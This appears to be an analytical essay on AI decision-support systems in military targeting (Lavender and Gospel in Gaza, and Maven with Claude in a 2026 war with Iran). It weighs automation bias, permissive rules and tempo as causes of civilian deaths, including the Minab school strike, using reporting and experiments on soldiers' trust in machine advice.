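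B. said that he checked dozens of people a day. At 20 seconds each, 50 checks take about 17 minutes, so the checks alone did not fill his shift. He may have had other work, but he said the checks were short because the staff, who had been more careful at first, had come to trust the system.

The formula for wrong approvals gives a rough upper limit. With 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 percent, Lavender would have marked 3,700 people wrongly. Checking that a target is male can remove only the women among them. If half of the 3,700 were women, 1,850 wrong approvals would remain, and if a tenth were women, 3,330 would. These figures are not estimates of deaths, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army reviewed this way, located or attacked.

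### Permissive rules or deference to the machine?

An officer who obeys an order to accept a program's output may not trust it at all, so the twenty-second check may not be automation bias, even though it looks like it. Several experts in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* hold commanders responsible. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch calls the ways the army used the systems "human decisions".

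The order of events supports them. Kingsley reports that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to attack even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, and rarely ten or more. According to +972 Magazine, the army approved the wide use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks after this order.

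Two attacks on the same man, who was correctly identified both times, show how much the rules mattered. In 2014 the air force warned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, and dropped a small projectile on his roof before bombing his home. Nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting, and killed him and 20 members of his family.

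Better identification might have saved relatively few people, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes, 10 of them on wrongly identified civilians, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians in total. If the army recognised and cancelled the 10 mistaken strikes, 60 of those people would live. If it kept making the mistakes but accepted only one bystander death per strike, 400 would live.

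There is also evidence of deference to the machine. B. said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Senior commanders, however, often could not have knowingly deferred to a machine because, according to The Washington Post, the intelligence reports they received did not specify whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Any knowing deference would therefore have occurred mainly among the analysts, or among the leaders who decided that 90 percent accuracy was good enough to drop further checks.

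Records from individual units could help separate the explanations. If analysts deferred to the software, they would have approved wrong suggestions even when they had the time, evidence and authority to reject them, and approved more errors from software than from human colleagues. If permissive rules were the main cause, civilian deaths per strike would have risen and fallen with the orders while the software stayed the same. The orders did change. From November 2023, for example, the IDF halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. But a before-and-after comparison would need to account for changes in the fighting and for residents fleeing.

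The comparison also requires knowing who died and whether each person was the intended target, a misidentified civilian or a bystander. Eleven officers told The New York Times that the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths when it reviewed its strikes, so some of the necessary records may not exist. An experiment with a replica of an Israeli system offers another way to study deference, without the pressures of the war.

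### When targets no longer run out

Faster target production can change a war even if every recommendation is correct. +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), compares Israel's campaigns in Gaza. The last column shows daily averages calculated from its figures.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
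| 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks of strikes in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it used up much of its target bank within days. The Washington Post reports that Gospel then refilled the bank fast enough for the bombing to continue uninterrupted.

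Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas its new system generated 100 a day in 2021. At that rate, the system would have supplied 3,500 targets over 35 days of the later campaign, less than a quarter of the 15,000 that Israel struck. The rest had to come from the existing target bank, faster production or a broader definition of a target. The order of 7 October added junior fighters and small ammunition stores to the definition.

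When analysts' time is scarce, commanders have an incentive to spend it on the most important targets. If targets take little work to produce, the list can extend to people of little military value, although bombing their homes endangers just as many relatives and neighbours. Suppose each strike is expected to kill two civilians and a lawyer considers that proportionate to its military value. Two hundred such strikes would kill 400 civilians, and 10,000 would kill 20,000. An officer who reviews one strike at a time never has to decide whether the total is acceptable.

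An order of 8 October allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, but the military removed this limit two days later. Officers also faced pressure to find targets. Five told The New York Times that many officers were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. One of +972 Magazine's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

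The supply of bombs then limited strikes more than the supply of targets did. By November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into precision weapons. One officer said the army stopped attacking junior militants in their homes mainly to save munitions for a possible war in Lebanon.

Israel chose much of this pace, since a strike on a junior militant asleep at home usually has no deadline, unlike a strike on a rocket crew about to fire. Israel's leaders would have seen a risk in waiting, because they believed the country faced an existential threat and feared a second invasion from Lebanon.

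An army can also bomb heavily without such software. In the first five days of the war, the IDF classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck as "power targets", mainly high-rises and public buildings. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that Hamas had some presence in every building in Gaza, so an officer looking for a reason to attack a tower could always find one. But software made it much easier to find the homes of thousands of individual suspects.

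### Could more analysis spare civilians?

The IDF says its tools have reduced civilian harm and made its analysts' work more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the IDF briefed on its AI in 2021, argues that finding an enemy's forces faster shortens a war and so reduces casualties. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) accepts that Gospel and Lavender could be a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if enough analysts investigated each result.

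An army can use the time it saves in finding a target to check who is nearby. In the most careful cases that Kingsley describes, officers hacked a suspect's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of a building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. If software saves an analyst a week, an hour-long check uses little of that time. The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and faster analysis may make more precautions feasible.

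Officers often lacked the time for such checks because they were pursuing so many targets. They relied instead on a model that divided Gaza into 620 areas and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels. If the model estimated that a quarter of an area's residents remained, officers typically assumed that a quarter of each building's residents did too. They would then expect a building that once housed 40 people to hold ten, although displaced relatives might have raised the number to 60. The model also missed people whose phones had no power and children who had no phones.

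The Washington Post describes a version of the model with a traffic-light display that turned green if a building's occupancy was 25 percent of normal or less. A soldier who used it said phoning the residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

Even a good estimate could be hours old by the time of the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. In November and December, air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians before attacks. According to internal assessments that Kingsley cites, the military did little or nothing in response for at least several weeks.

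## Tests of soldiers and cadets given machine advice

Some Israeli officers said that they or their colleagues accepted Lavender's suggestions with hardly any checking. But researchers who have given military people machine advice in experiments have mostly found that participants distrusted it or took little notice of it. Both could be true, because the experiments measured what people do when they are free to reject the advice.

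### Friend or enemy

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took part in an experiment on identifying aircraft. The task came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets' answers with those of the 702 members of the public in that survey who, like the cadets, were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those who knew more judged it better.

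Participants had either 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones. Once they had answered, a message gave them the opinion of an AI algorithm or a human analyst and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers made the opinion right or wrong at random. Participants then saw their first answer again and could keep or change it.

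The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer the AI gave | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting a right answer the AI gave | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

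The second and fourth rows describe the same behaviour but divide by different totals. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds with correct advice, where nobody could have followed a mistake. If the advice was wrong in half of the rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice (7.8 percent), and the public made 143 in about 796 (18 percent). The model estimates are close to these figures. They come from 870 rounds with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

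The higher rates are more useful to a commander who wants to know how many of a machine's errors a reviewer would let through, but even they are too low. Participants counted as following the advice only if they changed an answer, so those who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept to it did not count as following it.

The figures for rejecting right advice have the opposite fault, because the researchers seem to have counted people who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it. The 229 cases among the cadets amount to 89 percent of the roughly 258 rounds in which the advice was right. Cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them probably had the right answer before the advice arrived and had no reason to change it.

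The results can be roughly corrected by assuming that cadets did as well in the timed rounds as in practice. Right advice would then have contradicted a cadet's first answer about 59 times, and the cadet changed it in 29 of them. Wrong advice would have contradicted a correct first answer about 199 times, and the cadet changed it in 20. On this assumption, cadets were reluctant to change their answers but could often tell good advice from bad, accepting about half of the right corrections and a tenth of the wrong ones.

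### Were the cadets better trained?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, though they acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI knowledge and experience. They were also more sceptical, and on balance disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one still in testing, but whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference. Neither description had a significant effect on the public.

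However, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the researchers' model, which weakens the case that AI training caused the gap between the groups. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. The public identified 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, about what they would have scored by guessing, so they had little reason to stick with a first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

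The groups differed in other ways too. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, and they took the test three years later than the public sample, after chatbots had become common. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to test the same cadets before and after a course, or train only a random half of them.

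The experiment also cannot show whether time pressure increases automation bias, because every participant had a time limit and the researchers did not compare the 7-second rounds with the 10-second ones. They did not test errors of omission either, since participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### A replica of a targeting system

Two Israeli experiments came closer to real targeting decisions. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They ran the two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants considered simulated strikes. The intelligence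 about a target came from either AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

The researchers asked whether soldiers would defer to the machine because it seemed objective. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were instead more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

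The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer machine advice to human advice, but weaker evidence that they check machine advice well. Suppose officers approve 95 percent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 88 percent of those a program proposes. They favor the analysts, but they still approve most of the program's proposals. If a tenth of the program's targets are wrong, most of those errors could get through.

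A lower approval rate for the machine may reflect a sensible allowance for error by soldiers who hesitate to kill many bystanders on the advice of a program they cannot question. But if the program is more accurate than the human analysts, the same hesitation would lead them to choose worse targets.

American officers express a similar concern about civilians. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read short descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army used in a large war, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved.

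On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths affected trust the most, and trust fell to 0.47 when that number was highest. Whether China or Russia had also adopted the technology made no significant difference. This is surprising because advocates of military AI often cite competition with those countries.

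One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But the survey measured attitudes, and an officer who distrusts AI might still approve a machine's list at the end of a night shift. The survey also told officers how many civilians the technology had killed, which nobody knows when a recommendation arrives. Lushenko notes that it did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

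### What explanations change

In the second Israeli experiment, the gap between human and machine advice disappeared when participants saw more of the information behind each recommendation. A reader's comment on Schneier's post describes this information as three items of source data. The abstract says such features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

A higher approval rate shows only the first of these two benefits. Sources can help an officer find a mistake, but they can also make a mistaken recommendation more convincing. If a militant has given his phone away, as reportedly happened in Gaza, a program might still justify the target by listing the phone's contacts, its past locations and its arrival at the militant's home. All of this could be accurate even though the man holding the phone is not the militant. A recent photograph of that man or a recording of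 his voice would help more, because it could reveal the error.

In an experiment by the US National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts accepted recommendations more often when the agent varied the presentation each time. If changing the presentation can raise acceptance, a military that judges an explanation by how many users accept the advice may choose the most persuasive display.

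Kahn and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The same research supports designs that make users verify the output independently. Both verifying the output and reading an explanation take time. An officer who spends ten seconds on each of three sources needs half a minute, which is longer than the shortest review reported from Gaza.

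### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment with a simpler kind of help, software that draws a box around an object in a video and names it. In the experiment, 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

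*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that AI labels made no significant difference to how often 54 trainees made the right decision after seeing clear clips. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need the labels. When 27 other trainees saw darker, blurred clips, correct decisions fell from 77.6 percent to 69.4 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people in that round, the researchers could have missed a moderate effect.

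One series of clips featured an oddly shaped camera. The researchers estimated that when the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees made the right decision 94 percent of the time if the person held a rifle and 32 percent of the time if the person held the camera. In the camera case, about two-thirds of them would have shot someone who posed no threat. Correct labels did not improve decisions overall in that series. Trainees were very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

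Several features of the experiment encouraged participants to ignore the software. The briefing warned them that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Some felt that 20 seconds was a long time and that nothing was urgent. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that more time pressure might have increased reliance on the software, and recommend testing this.

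The trainees also saw as many wrong labels as correct ones. An aid that is right half the time is useless for choosing between two answers, so they lost nothing on average by ignoring it. The West Point advice was also right about half the time. Researchers include many errors because a short session would otherwise yield too few to count, but frequent errors teach attentive participants to be suspicious. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Good software may therefore produce more deference than the unreliable aids in these two experiments did.

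### Why war reports point the other way

Accounts of the war in Gaza describe much less resistance to machine advice. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine, draws on the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine. It argues that human review becomes a formality as the time between detection and strike shrinks. RUSI judges that the Israeli military used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

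Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably incorrect, and that the program's use instead reflected the level of confidence commanders accepted. The footnote is too sweeping, because the Washington Post reporting it cites describes very brief checks as well as long ones. The level of confidence commanders accepted may still explain much of the conflict with the experiments.

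Participants in an experiment are free to reject the machine's advice. Nobody ordered the West Point cadets to accept the algorithm's answers, and the Australian trainees had no quota of people to shoot. In Gaza, the reported orders and pressure to find targets could have led even sceptical officers to approve them. Kahn and colleagues accept that procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could do harm even if individuals are not biased. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

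The tests also involved fewer decisions than officers make in war. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and had ten timed rounds, and the Australian trainees made 12 decisions. A single short session can't show how an officer who reviews dozens of targets a day for weeks may tire and come to trust the software, as the Israeli officer B. said his colleagues had.

Participants might approve a simulated strike carelessly because it kills nobody. But they might also refuse one more readily than an officer at war, who may be grieving or angry and may think that a militant who escapes today will kill a comrade tomorrow. According to the reader's comment on Schneier's post, participants in the Israeli experiments who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is right, the mood of an army after an attack like that of 7 October 2023 could reduce the effect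 of its caution about machines.

Participants also know they are being studied, and another reader of Schneier's post wondered whether this changed how the Israeli personnel behaved. People who have read about Lavender can guess why a researcher is comparing AI with human analysts, and may want to appear careful. This could explain some of the aversion, but not why it was stronger when more civilians were at risk, unless participants also thought caution would look best in those cases. Officers in a war are watched too, but possibly by commanders who want a longer target list.

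How armies divide the work may matter more than any of these influences on individuals. In the Israeli experiments, soldiers knew whether a machine or a person had supplied the intelligence, and they were most averse to the machine when the expected civilian harm was high. In Gaza, senior commanders often did not know the source, so they could not react to it in this way. According to B., analysts checked a target's identity before likely civilian deaths were examined, so they might not see the number of bystanders that could prompt a closer look.

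The laboratory findings best fit the explanation that orders, habit and the division of work produced much of the deference reported from Gaza. They are evidence against the claim that soldiers naturally tend to obey machines. But they give little reason to expect soldiers to question machine advice when their army's procedures don't allow it.

Even strong aversion might not reduce the number of strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved 90 percent of the human-found targets and half of the machine-generated ones, they would approve 90 of the former and 9,125 of the latter. He considers this increase in scale a more profound danger than bias, though he acknowledges that his argument is theoretical.

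### An experiment that could settle it

To find out why reviewers defer to machine advice, researchers would need to reproduce their working conditions as well as the interface. Experienced targeting officers could review recommendations in a replica of the system over several full shifts. Most recommendations would be correct, but a few would contain planted errors that the officers could detect from the evidence available to them. The researchers would also leave some genuine targets unflagged to test for errors of omission.

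They would then vary four conditions at random: whether the screen attributes the recommendation to a program, a person or nobody; whether officers have 20 seconds or ten minutes; whether they have a quota; and whether a commander has told them the list is already good enough to use. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern of results.

| Possible cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | Officers accept more wrong recommendations from the program than from a person, even with enough time and no quota |
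| Too little time | Errors rise under the 20-second limit, whoever made the recommendation |
| Quotas or orders | Errors rise when the quota or the commander's instruction is added, even with ten minutes for each review |
| Habit | Officers catch errors in the first shifts and miss more of them later |

Several causes could operate together, and a quota might matter only when time is short, so the researchers would need to test the conditions in combination. They should also count the correct recommendations that officers reject, because officers who refuse everything would catch every error but also discard all the good advice.

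Such an experiment would take a lot of officers' time because errors have to be rare to be realistic. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 80 wrong recommendations in each of the two conditions they compare to detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent in the share of errors that officers miss. Officers would have to review 160 recommendations per condition if half were wrong, but 4,000 if 2 percent were wrong, and more in practice because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. At ten minutes each, 4,000 reviews take 667 hours, or about 83 eight-hour shifts.

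An armed force could spread this work over its regular exercises, in which targeting staff already review long lists. It could tell staff that some exercises contain planted errors, but not which, to reduce the effect of being observed. It could also compare the results with its wartime logs, if these record how long each review took and how often officers said no.

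## Maven in the Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Maven Smart System, a decision support system, helped American officers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the first morning, American missiles also hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Public information about the school strike comes mainly from satellite images, lists of the dead and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

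### From sensor data to a strike order

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search the drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts used to consult separate systems and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, recalled that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

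The table follows a strike through the platform, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone images | Checks the label and selects the target |
| Choosing a weapon | Proposes and ranks units that could attack, with their distance, fuel and time to strike | Compares them and picks one |
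| Striking | Carries the order from the same screen | Gives the order |
| Assessing | Displays new images of the target | Judges the damage |

The software can also draft courses of action that include the direction of attack and the munitions, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to do this work across eight or nine systems, moving detections from one to the next by hand. A person still has to order the strike, so Maven is decision support with a human in the loop.

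In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven's algorithms, whose accuracy fell below 30 percent in snow. These figures are almost three years old. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the corps' exercises of that period, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

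Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

### What Claude did

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, became part of the platform after Palantir announced a partnership in November 2024 to run it on classified networks. Language models learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Separate computer-vision programs find tanks and launchers in images. A former Maven technology chief told Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of those detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts develop courses of action. Albergotti (2026) adds in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Claude scans and summarises documents.

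Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Klare writes that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list after each round of damage reports. Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude sorts and summarises records that come from elsewhere, though even sorting influences which records an officer sees first.

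An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the military, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure measures accuracy.

The Pentagon was trying to remove Claude from its systems when the war began. Anthropic had refused to drop terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Neither restriction covered Claude's reported use in Iran, because people ordered the strikes.

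### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000, which CSIS quotes, comes from CSET's study of the 18th Airborne Corps. According to the study, the corps's performance in its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched that of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

An exercise is easier than a war because nobody is under fire and the organisers know where the targets are. The comparison also covers only the targeting cell, which relies on intelligence that other people collect and update. Software that helps the cell does not necessarily reduce their work. The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands to help develop targets.

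The main database of target records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, long before Maven, and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Maven therefore made it much faster to use target records but did little to make them more accurate.

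### One target every 86 seconds

CSIS estimates that the first day's 1,000 targets were ten times as many as the military could have struck before Maven. Later counts, for 12 and 38 days, show a slower pace. The 12-day count comes from a Washington Post report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), and the 38-day count from a White House statement that Klare cites.

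| Period from 28 February | US targets struck | Average per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | 458 | 3.1 minutes |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes |

The 86 seconds are the average time between targets struck, not the time an officer had to review each one. Review time could have been far longer because many teams worked in parallel and much of the review took place before the war. The United States had been listing potential targets in Iran for decades, and the Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" preparing for this campaign. However, planners added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the war.

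Former officers told Albergotti that people normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 50 reviewers each worked 16 hours in that period, they would have 48 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, while ten reviewers would have less than ten minutes. The military has not disclosed how many people rechecked the targets or how long they took, so the strike rate alone is not enough to judge whether the reviews were careful.

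### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 a fence separated the building from the rest of the base. Watchtowers were removed, and the school gained three public entrances, a sports field painted on asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

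The Associated Press reconstructed the morning of the attack in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Two younger relatives had declined a lift from him because their own father was on his way.

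A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties. The provincial governor gave the time as 10:45, and some witnesses counted three strikes. The weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States used in this war. They and other munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound.

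Counts of the dead vary.

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Not given separately |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 |

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, which makes its minimum the best-supported figure. Some reports give 168 children and 14 adults, probably because someone mistook the early total for the number of children. A UN mission also counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

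### How the error survived

By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible. The DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target, and officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, used those data to create the coordinates for the strike. It is less clear what the planners thought the building contained. One person told the Washington Post that the building's entry described a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

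Later reporting shows how many times someone could have corrected the mistake.

| When | Opportunity | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | Satellite images show the new fence and entrances | The target database still lists a military site |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | The same |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the site has changed | The note stays in a tool with no link to the target database |
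| After 2019 | Staff review the target again | They revalidate it |
| December 2025 | A satellite image shows people playing in the yard | The staff preparing targets still do not know it is a school |
| Just before the war | MIDB and MARS both display warnings that the data need updating | Senior commanders bypass the warnings |

Yuan (2026) summarises CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Three people familiar with the matter told CNN that Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets. Analysts were short of time and first updated "high-tier" targets that could move and threaten American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many "low-tier" entries remained out of date, including the one for the school.

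Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but the Los Angeles Times could not determine whether anyone ordered an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Pentagon inquiry in September 2026, based on officials who knew its findings. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises the causes Bloomberg reported as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. These causes suggest three possible explanations for the strike, some better supported than others: people failed to correct the data, they trusted Maven too much, and the tempo removed checks.

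### Old data

By every account, the target record was wrong. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which they attributed to human error. A close precedent dates from 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three Chinese citizens.

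"Outdated imagery" is a slightly misleading description of the problem in Minab. According to The Decoder, the pictures used for the target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019, when the school already had its wall, entrances and play area. Someone who compared them with a picture from 2013, or who knew to look for a school, could have noticed the mistake. Albergotti reports that a scan of Iranian business listings also turned up the school.

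The analyst in 2019 recognised the change, so the failure was at least as much in passing on information as in collecting it. On Vincennes, too, correct data about the airliner was available a few feet from the captain. Bad data explains why the school was on the list, but it does not explain why commanders used the list without checking it, because the databases displayed warnings that the entries were old.

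### Reliance on Maven

Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Washington Post's sources said more generally that, while planners prepared the campaign, Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Officers who saw the site in such a list may have assumed that the system had checked the intelligence behind it. A ten-year-old classification can look as reliable as a drone image from the same day if both appear as symbols on the same map.

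Nobody has published what the reviewers saw, or whether they would have checked the site more carefully if a person had recommended it. "Heavy reliance on AI" could therefore mean automation bias, or simply that the staff used Maven for most of their work. The headline of a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), goes further than the article's own summary of Bloomberg's findings, which lists overreliance on AI and staffing cuts among four contributing causes.

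The target probably did not originate with Maven. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Albergotti's sources describe the base as a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance, and say the military's AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. On this account, image recognition played little part in the mistake, so Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks does not help explain it.

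Software might even have caught the error. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have noticed the changes, because it can compare far more images and public records than people can. But reviewers commonly asked for a computer comparison of satellite images only after noticing something odd themselves.

The bypassed warnings complicate the idea that people deferred to machines. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. Commanders accepted the software's target data but overrode its warning that the data might be wrong. If they had trusted the system completely, they would have stopped to update the entry.

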